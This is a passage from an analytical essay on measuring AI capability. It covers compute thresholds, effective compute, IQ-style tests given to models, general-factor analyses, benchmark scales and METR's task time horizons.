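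It took less than two. In 2026, the competition entry that Frieder described scored 87% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for under 50 cents a puzzle. This shows how unreliable a single figure for yearly savings can be. Because the entry was built for such puzzles, it doesn't show that general-purpose models became cheaper at the same rate. Ord's objection to the original comparison still holds. Tools such as web search can also raise a model's scores without adding to its training total.

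### How compute thresholds fail

These gaps now affect laws that rely on compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude releases were trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, like the one in California's SB 53, would therefore not cover some of the most capable models in the world. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of capability.

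*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) points out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so a large uncounted final stage cannot explain it. The post calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. If better methods allow smaller clusters to produce a dangerous model, inspectors may be monitoring the wrong clusters.

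Another user, Vladimir Nesov, cautions in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and that newer methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three. On those guesses, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is beyond most organisations. The guesses could easily be wrong, but the reasoning is sound. A threshold has to follow the compute that a dangerous capability currently requires, which falls as methods improve, even while the largest training runs grow.

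Raising a compute threshold in step with the largest training runs keeps the number of covered models manageable, but makes the threshold less useful because it lets through models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier. Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, still sees some value in thresholds as a first filter. It also suggests regulating whole companies or particular uses of AI. Regulating companies seems the more promising of the two because regulators would not have to decide which FLOP belong to which model.

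### Effective compute

People who measure progress by compute respond to all this by counting better methods as extra compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and methods become six times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. A model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP this year would then be equivalent to one trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP using last year's methods.

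This appears to keep the advantages of a FLOP count, including its true zero and equal steps, while correcting its main fault. But the efficiency factor has to come from somewhere. In Ho and colleagues' model, if the reference methods have quality $b_0$, a model's effective compute is

$$E = F \times e^{(b - b_0)/k}$$

The model also defines $b$ as $C - k \ln F$, because $b$ is whatever part of capability compute does not explain. Substituting this gives

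$$E = F \times \frac{e^{(C - b_0)/k}}{F} = e^{(C - b_0)/k}$$

Training compute has cancelled out. All that remains is the capability score $C$, converted to a different scale.

Chinchilla scored 6.9 ECI points higher than Gopher. At the Llama 2 rate of 19.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap means Chinchilla had 2.3 times Gopher's effective compute. This is the product of a factor of about 1.17 from extra training compute and about 1.97 from better methods. If DeepMind turned out to have used twice as much compute for Chinchilla as believed, the factor for methods would halve, but effective compute would still be 2.3 times Gopher's because it is calculated from the score gap.

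When the efficiency factor comes from pretraining loss, researchers estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new model's loss, and call that amount effective compute. Effective compute is then also a measurement of loss, expressed in FLOP.

The ratios also depend heavily on the slope. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 ECI points above GPT-5, which is about one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale. Their average slope implies that Fable 5.2 has about 400 times GPT-5's effective compute. With the same two test scores, the Llama 2 slope gives a ratio of about 150, and the Llama 3.1 slope gives more than 4,000. The 400-fold figure assumes that a slope fitted to Meta's models of 2023 and 2024 also holds for the leading models of 2026, so it is not a direct measurement of the ratio.

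Effective compute can still be useful to a developer. Suppose a laboratory tests a new method in small models and finds that it needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss. If the saving holds at larger scales, a run with ten times the previous compute should perform as well as the old method would with thirty times. Because the laboratory makes this prediction before the large run, the result can prove it wrong. Davidson's point about scale shows how the prediction might fail. When finished models are compared, though, effective compute is calculated from their scores, so it adds no information to them and can't serve as independent evidence that capability is growing.

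### Compute for research and for running copies

Unlike a test score, ordinary compute, counted in real FLOP, limits how fast researchers can improve AI and how many copies of a finished model can run.

Researchers find better methods by trying out ideas, and each trial needs computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is

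$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times R^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $R$ is the compute available for experiments. Ten times as much labour with the same compute would speed progress up by $10^{0.55}$, or 3.5 times. Ten times as much of both would speed it up tenfold. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli says that the main conclusion does not rest on this exact equation. The general point is plausible, because researchers who can't test their ideas don't find out which ones work.

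If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress also comes from compute, used in experiments rather than in the final training run. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and the amount is growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At 2024 rental prices, the chips for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP cost about $70 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Part of the rest goes to serving customers and part to research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits his statement that the final training runs were fairly small. A company's total supply of compute is probably a better guide to how quickly it can improve its models than the FLOP used to train any one of them.

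A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, so running one copy at 50 tokens a second takes $10^{13}$ FLOP per second. Colossus 2 can do about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second. If its chips reached a fifth of their top speed, it could run about 30 million copies at once, and a data centre twice as large could run 60 million. Long documents and memory limits would reduce these numbers, but the number of copies would still grow roughly in proportion to the hardware.

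This limit already matters in practice. According to a summary in Epoch AI's overview of scaling, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Algorithmic progress also affects how many copies can run. If distillation produced an equally capable model half the size, the same data centre could run about twice as many copies.

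## Whether an IQ or a general factor means the same in machines as in people

Computing power means the same thing in every machine. Test scores are harder to interpret because psychologists developed the tests, and the statistics for combining them, for people. A high IQ or a strong general factor may not imply the same things about language models as it does about people.

### Human IQ tests given to models

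The best-known results come from the online *IQ Test* of Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs. It gives people 25 minutes to solve 35 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. To test a model, someone shows it the pictures or describes them in words, counts the correct answers and looks up the IQ of a person with the same count. Jaš (2025) placed models on the human bell curve in this way and found that those released in the previous year were often in the top tenth.

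Maxim Lott of the website TrackingAI gave the Mensa test to OpenAI's o1, which answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Because the questions are public and a model may have seen them during training, Lott wrote a second set and kept it offline. The table combines results of TrackingAI-style tests from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, Aigazine's *Grok4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* and Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026).

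| Model | Published questions | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 136 | 116 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | – |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | – |
| GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision) | 145 | – |

About one person in 120 scores above 136, and one in seven scores above 116, so o3's rank among people depends heavily on which set of questions it gets. Contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data, probably explains some of the gap. The unpublished questions may also be harder, but that alone would lower every model's score by a similar amount, and Grok-4 lost only half as much as o3. The sets have so few questions, though, that a couple of lucky answers can shift a score by several points. Both models stayed well above the human average on the unpublished set, so memorised answers can't fully explain their scores.

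A change of format can matter as much. Haznitrama and colleagues turned Raven-style puzzles into grids of letters and symbols and gave models the same 200 puzzles twice, first with eight options to choose from and then with no options, so that the models had to write the answer. With options, Grok 4 Fast scored 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and GPT-5 scored 54.0%. Without them, GPT-5 rose to 60.5%, while Grok fell to 55.5% and Claude to 38.5%, which moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. Nine people who tried the text puzzles scored about the same either way, 43.0% and 44.4%.

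People found the puzzles much harder as text than as pictures, on which an earlier study had recorded a human average of 81.4%. The models generally did better with text. A tester can therefore place the best models above or below the average person by choosing how to present the puzzles.

Some writers calculate an IQ without an IQ test. The post *What AI scores while we can still keep score* uses mathematics competitions. About one American in 8 million earns a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is as rare as an IQ of 177. AI systems earned perfect scores in July 2026, so the post gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177. The achievement is real, but calling it an IQ overstates what it shows. A person with a perfect score could almost certainly also read a bus timetable and count the chairs in a room, but the score doesn't show that the AI systems can.

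### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the missing condition. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{ability})$$

Equal scores can reflect different abilities if the questions that are hard for people are easy for a machine, and the reverse. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a test has equal numbers of counting questions and olympiad mathematics questions, all with a slope of 1 in the item response formula. For people, the counting questions have a difficulty of −3 and the mathematics questions have a difficulty of 3. A person with an ability of 0 gets 95% of the counting and 5% of the mathematics right, or half the test. If the difficulties are reversed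 for a model with an ability of 0, it also gets half the test right, but with 5% of the counting and 95% of the mathematics.

The problem gets worse if the test makers drop the counting questions, which they have good reason to do because nearly everybody gets them right. The model's score then rises to 95%. A person with that score would have an ability of 6, three points above the difficulty of the mathematics questions, and would get more than 99.9% of the counting questions right, while the model would still get only 5% right.

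If every question were harder for models by the same amount, this would look like lower ability, and the scale would still work. A different order of difficulty, with questions that are easy for people being hard for models and the reverse, would suggest that the scale doesn't work for models.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google found such a difference in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 groups of four, and within a group they differ only in details such as names or layout.

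The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7% on single attempts to 18.6%.

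Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 99% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. But the errors were not random. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three versions 11 times in total.

Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-in-a-row rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

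Four people also attempted each of 315 candidate questions without tools. They were least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on the visual ones (84%). The models averaged 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and −1 means the reverse order. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which the models had trouble doing.

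This is the most direct evidence that a score doesn't mean the same in both groups, although the selection of questions may exaggerate the difference. The writers kept only questions that at least one of several models had failed. In logic, where models are strong, they would have needed trickier questions, which people may also have failed. The human figures also come from the 315 candidate questions, while the model figures come from the 136 that passed later checks. The exam doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at easy questions overall. On the 136 final questions, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether people could be right 16 times in a row.

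Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar difference without choosing questions that models fail. In their test of spatial working memory, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. On the hard picture version, people scored 0.88 out of 1 from memory. When they could see a record of their moves, they scored about 0.98 across all versions. The models had this record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. So the score mostly reflected memory in people and the ability to use pictures in models, although only 11 people and 10 models took part.

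### Scoring models against a theory of human abilities

If models are so uneven, a tester could score each ability separately and see how many reach the human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score.

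| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

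The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could learn something in one conversation and keep it for later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that developers hide such gaps with workarounds, such as having a model reread a very long text every time because it cannot remember it. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of such aids in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where he compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who may not write anything down. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A model's tools matter for the work it can do, but anyone comparing minds has to decide which tools both sides may use.

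*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that fixing the abilities in advance prevents a developer from passing by excelling at only a few favourable ones. But it objects that covering many areas is different from coping with new conditions, and that the definition doesn't make clear whether it is enough for a model to perform well when prompted.

The total depends on the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

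A deeper objection is that the ten abilities come from correlations among people. Kearns argues against applying a whole theory of human cognition to language models, since people do not have scaling laws or train on leaked test questions. He also reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their benchmarks into categories from the same theory, but no version fitted the data acceptably. That weakens the claim that the list describes how models work. The list can still serve as a checklist of things that educated adults can do, which is all the definition strictly requires. But the total is then a percentage of a checklist, so the rise from 27% to 57% doesn't mean that intelligence doubled.

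### A general factor as a summary and as a cause

The general factor depends less on human categories than an IQ does, since it comes from the models' own scores. But Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical fact that one number summarises most of the differences in a set of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the scores to rise and fall together. Finding psychometric *g* does not imply that psychological *g* exists, and psychologists still disagree about whether it exists in people.

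In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of the general factor that doesn't require a general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and every test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, and if all the skills count equally, the tests will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although none of the skills is general. In another theory, mutualism, separate abilities become correlated because they help each other develop.

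If a general factor in machines is a common cause of their abilities, developers could raise all those abilities at once by improving it. If the factor only summarizes test scores, a rising score means that the tested abilities improved, but others may not have.

Krakauer studied how the factor changed over time, using the scores on 14 benchmarks of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, called the first component. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the programming test HumanEval and GPQA Diamond), and the first component captured 90% of the variance in those scores. He then left out GPQA Diamond and analysed four periods separately.

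| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Krakauer attributes it to developers beginning to specialise, after all had relied on larger networks and more data. He suggests that a second factor appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall widely.

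Four models are too few to support this, and Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive and unconfirmed. His own check shows that the 64% means little. He shuffled the scores of seven models so that any correlation was accidental, and the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often.

The evidence for a smaller fall is better. On the five-benchmark set, with seven models in each period, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain this drop because the models in each period came out so close together. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so the earlier group probably mixed weaker and stronger models, which raises correlations. Scores near the top of a benchmark also have less room to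 vary, which lowers correlations. Some specialisation seems likely, but how much is uncertain.

Krakauer also removed the general component and examined the correlations in what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond went together, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, but seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs. The average therefore doesn't support Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Which benchmarks went together is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it.

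### Rival explanations of the factor

Model size is the explanation for a general factor in machines with the most data behind it. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult part of BIG-bench. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. After he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in people.

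Kearns's results don't fully support his view that the factor is a stand-in for size. The dominant factor split into smaller ones in his preferred statistical model, which includes size, but it split in almost the same way in a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the ceiling at 100%. The rescaling, rather than the allowance for size, therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor. And if larger AI models do better at everything because they are more capable, size is a cause of general ability rather than a competing explanation for the scores.

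Release date also accounts for a modest part of the factor. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from the five-benchmark scores, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive.

Shared training data is harder to test as an explanation for the correlations. Most developers train on much the same web pages, which mainly makes their models alike, and scores can correlate across models only if the models differ. The data could still produce a general factor, without any common mechanism, if some developers collected more of it or filtered it better and so improved their models on many subjects at once.

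Finally, developers work to improve on all the benchmarks that buyers and journalists look at. A company with more money and staff can raise all its scores, so the scores will correlate even if each improvement was separate. People who take a battery of tests rarely prepare for every one. If this were the main cause of the general factor in machines, the factor should be weaker on tests that developers had not aimed at. There is some evidence that it is. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, but on Humanity's First Exam it came ninth of 18 for consistency, at 73.7%. Counting its refusals and unfinished answers as correct would raise that only to 76.9%. Still, smaller and older models mostly did worse on the exam too, so general strength carried over to some extent.

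Ilić and Gignac found a general factor but, as Krakauer reports, they think that benchmark results justify speaking of achievement more than of intelligence. They compare the factor to what the psychologist Raymond Cattell called crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet draws a similar distinction between skill and intelligence. Their conclusion fits their data, since most of their tests were of academic knowledge, but such tests could hardly have revealed fluid intelligence. The models they tested also predated the first reasoning models.

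### Prediction without a cause

A defender of a general score can accept most of these objections, because a score is useful if it predicts results nobody has measured yet, whatever produces the correlations. Doctors use body temperature in this way, although many different illnesses raise it.

There is good evidence that general scores predict how models perform on other tasks. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues of 77 models and seven benchmarks, in which the first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three explained 96.7%. Ruan and colleagues used models' scores on these three components, with a formula fitted to weaker models, to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. The predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter counts.

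Kearns's own experiment supports the same conclusion. He held back each of his 19 tasks in turn, fitted three methods to the lower-scoring models, and predicted how the best models would do on the missing task. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using components like Ruan's, and 1.16 using his preferred method. The difference between the last two was too small to rule out chance, but both errors were less than half the error from size alone. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a good deal of information that size does not, which is evidence against the idea that the factor is just a measure of size.

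These predictions about models are based on evidence from other models. An IQ score supports a different kind of prediction, because its meaning comes from what people with that score can usually do. A teacher who learns that a pupil has an IQ of 145 can safely assume that the pupil can count the mugs in a picture, but someone would still have to test whether a model with the same score can do it.

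## Whether one point on a score is always worth the same

A score can predict how a model will do on new tasks even if a point isn't worth the same everywhere on the scale, but claims about the pace of progress depend on points being worth the same. Someone who says that AI improved faster this year than last is comparing the sizes of two gains, and someone who says that it has plateaued means that recent gains are close to zero. A ranking of models can't support either claim because it doesn't show how large the gains are.

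A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark is 10 percentage points, and a rise from 90% to 96% is 6, so the first looks larger. Statisticians often prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale the first rise goes from 0 to 0.41 and the second from 2.20 to 3.18, a gain of 0.98, so the second is now more than twice as large. Both scales are reasonable. Percentage points measure how many more questions a model gets right in every hundred, while on the log-odds scale cutting errors from 10 in a hundred to 4 counts for more than cutting them from 50 to 40.

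The same scores can show progress slowing in percentage points but speeding up in log-odds. Suppose the best model scores 80% one year, 88% the next and 94% the year after. The yearly gain falls from 8 points to 6, but in log-odds it rises from 0.61 to 0.76.

### Whether benchmarks give more than an order

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so one point can represent different amounts of capability at different places on the scale. A benchmark score is linked to the ability being tested, such as mathematics, and that ability is linked to general capability. Scores can put systems in the right order even if these links are loose. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better. Both links would have to be almost exact for the size of a gap in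 scores to show the size of the gap in general capability.

Points on a score are sometimes all worth the same. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time measures almost exactly what "fast" means. Running speed also helps in football, but nobody can convert it into units of footballing ability. Lewis thinks that AI benchmarks are like football, and that the value of a point depends on the task. For an autopilot, removing the last fraction of a percent of errors may matter more than all the earlier improvement. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in a few of its attempts would already be enormously valuable, and raising its success rate would add less.

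This is a good argument against saying that one model is twice as capable as another, but a weaker one against rough comparisons of gaps. Lewis accepts that people can often rank gaps as well as levels, and gives the example that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. We can likewise say that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between two versions of the same model released months apart. But a claim that progress sped up by a third is much more precise and needs a real unit.

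### How much depends on the assumed curve

Supporters of item response theory can reply that it supplies a unit that means the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, tests differ only in difficulty, and the gap between two AI models in the log-odds of a correct answer is the same on every test. Suppose two AI models score 50% and 73% on an easy test, and 12% and 27% on a hard one. The gaps are 23 and 15 percentage points, but both are 1.0 in log-odds. If real scores followed this pattern across many tests, the unit would mean the same on all of them. Chess ratings work this way, since an extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent.

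Lewis grants that a set of benchmarks with this property would give equal steps, but only in the ability to answer benchmark questions. Existing benchmarks don't have the property. Some separate models much more sharply than others, so the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark its own slope. Its equal steps depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted sideways or stretched. If each benchmark could follow any rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

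The choice of curve matters much more near the top of a test than in the middle. In percentage points, the rise from 90% to 96% is 0.6 times the size of the rise from 50% to 60%. It is 2.4 times the size with the logistic curve, 1.9 times with the very similar cumulative bell curve, and 15 times with the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. The three curves nearly agree in the middle, where they make the rise from 60% to 70% between 1.07 and 1.24 times as large as the rise from 50% to 60%.

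These figures are for a single test, and scores on many overlapping tests would rule out a badly fitting curve. Distances between models are therefore most trustworthy when several benchmarks connect the models and they score near the middle of each, and least trustworthy when the scores are near the ceiling.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the index as a whole. The index's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. But this is only limited reassurance, because ranks don't show how far apart models are, and they would climb faster if a company split one large improvement into ten releases.

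Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If new benchmarks concentrate on programming, a model that is especially good at programming will move ahead partly because the mix of tests has changed. And if new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones did, the software can distinguish this from faster progress only by relying on the assumed curve.

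### Human working time as a unit

METR tried to avoid an arbitrary scale by measuring tasks in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take people a few seconds, and one of the harder ones, speeding up a program for testing share trades, takes about eight hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

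To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

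$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the predicted chance of success is 50%. The formula is the same as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of $t$ in place of difficulty.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. The curve predicts success on 70% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 30% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

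The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI works on it. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% prediction can also average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project may need much less than two hours to do what took them two hours.

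The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The exact shape of the curve relating human time to success seems to matter little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, then tried an alternative curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both curves gave much the same rankings and similar horizons.

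### Whether every doubling is the same size

Time, like computing power, has a true zero and equal steps, so Lee suggests that GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, can do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds. But the ratio compares working times and may not apply to capability.

Lewis shows the problem with treating every extra minute of a model's time horizon as equal progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. By that measure, this one update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier AI research had added in going from zero to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more believable answer, because the update added 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

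Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. An adult recalls a multiplication table at once, while a child who has not learned it has to calculate each answer. METR's own engineers did maintenance tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the people it hired, but few would say they were ten times as capable. If Lewis is right, horizons that double at regular intervals may reflect steady growth in ability. The raw scores are consistent with this, because each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. They do not prove it, since exponential growth in ability could equally produce a steady rise in scores.

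Doublings are a better unit than minutes, but they may not all be equal either. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and estimated each task's difficulty partly from which models had solved it.

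The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do 3-minute tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took far more, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. A well-known stretch of METR's chart runs from GPT-4 to o1, which had horizons of 4 and 40 minutes in Lee's figures. Most of that tenfold increase lies in the flat part, so it reflects a smaller gain in ability than a tenfold increase elsewhere on the curve would.

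Nguyen and Fithian's curve was better than a straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 measures they used. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to be certain. Still, the flat stretch is visible in the raw success rates, so the fitting method is unlikely to have created it.

They recommend two checks before comparing horizons. The first is whether human time predicts difficulty for AI. It does for METR's software tasks overall, but they report that METR found only a weak relationship in tests of video understanding, and that another group found the same across a broad range of paid work. The second is whether the relationship is equally steep at all task lengths. Its steepness changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and they warn that it could flatten or steepen again in tasks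 longer than METR's, which a straight-line model would not show.

One of Nguyen and Fithian's results partly supports METR's chart. Besides time horizons, their model gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record ability well but have slightly wrong times on its axis. Lewis's objection still applies to the ability scores, because they too depend on a logistic curve.

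### Where the tasks run out

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's February progress report (2026) described even the new suite as nearly saturated. That month, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, it corrected a calculation error, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

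The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the point where it succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, none of which was longer than about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the original estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

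With few long tasks, the estimate also depends more on the assumed curve. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, when it had failed a few. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) had pointed out in another note that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

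The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates for tasks nobody has finished are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than recorded, since some are at the top of the list only because the people who did them were slow. Limiting every task to eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10–15%, so such errors don't explain most of the increase.

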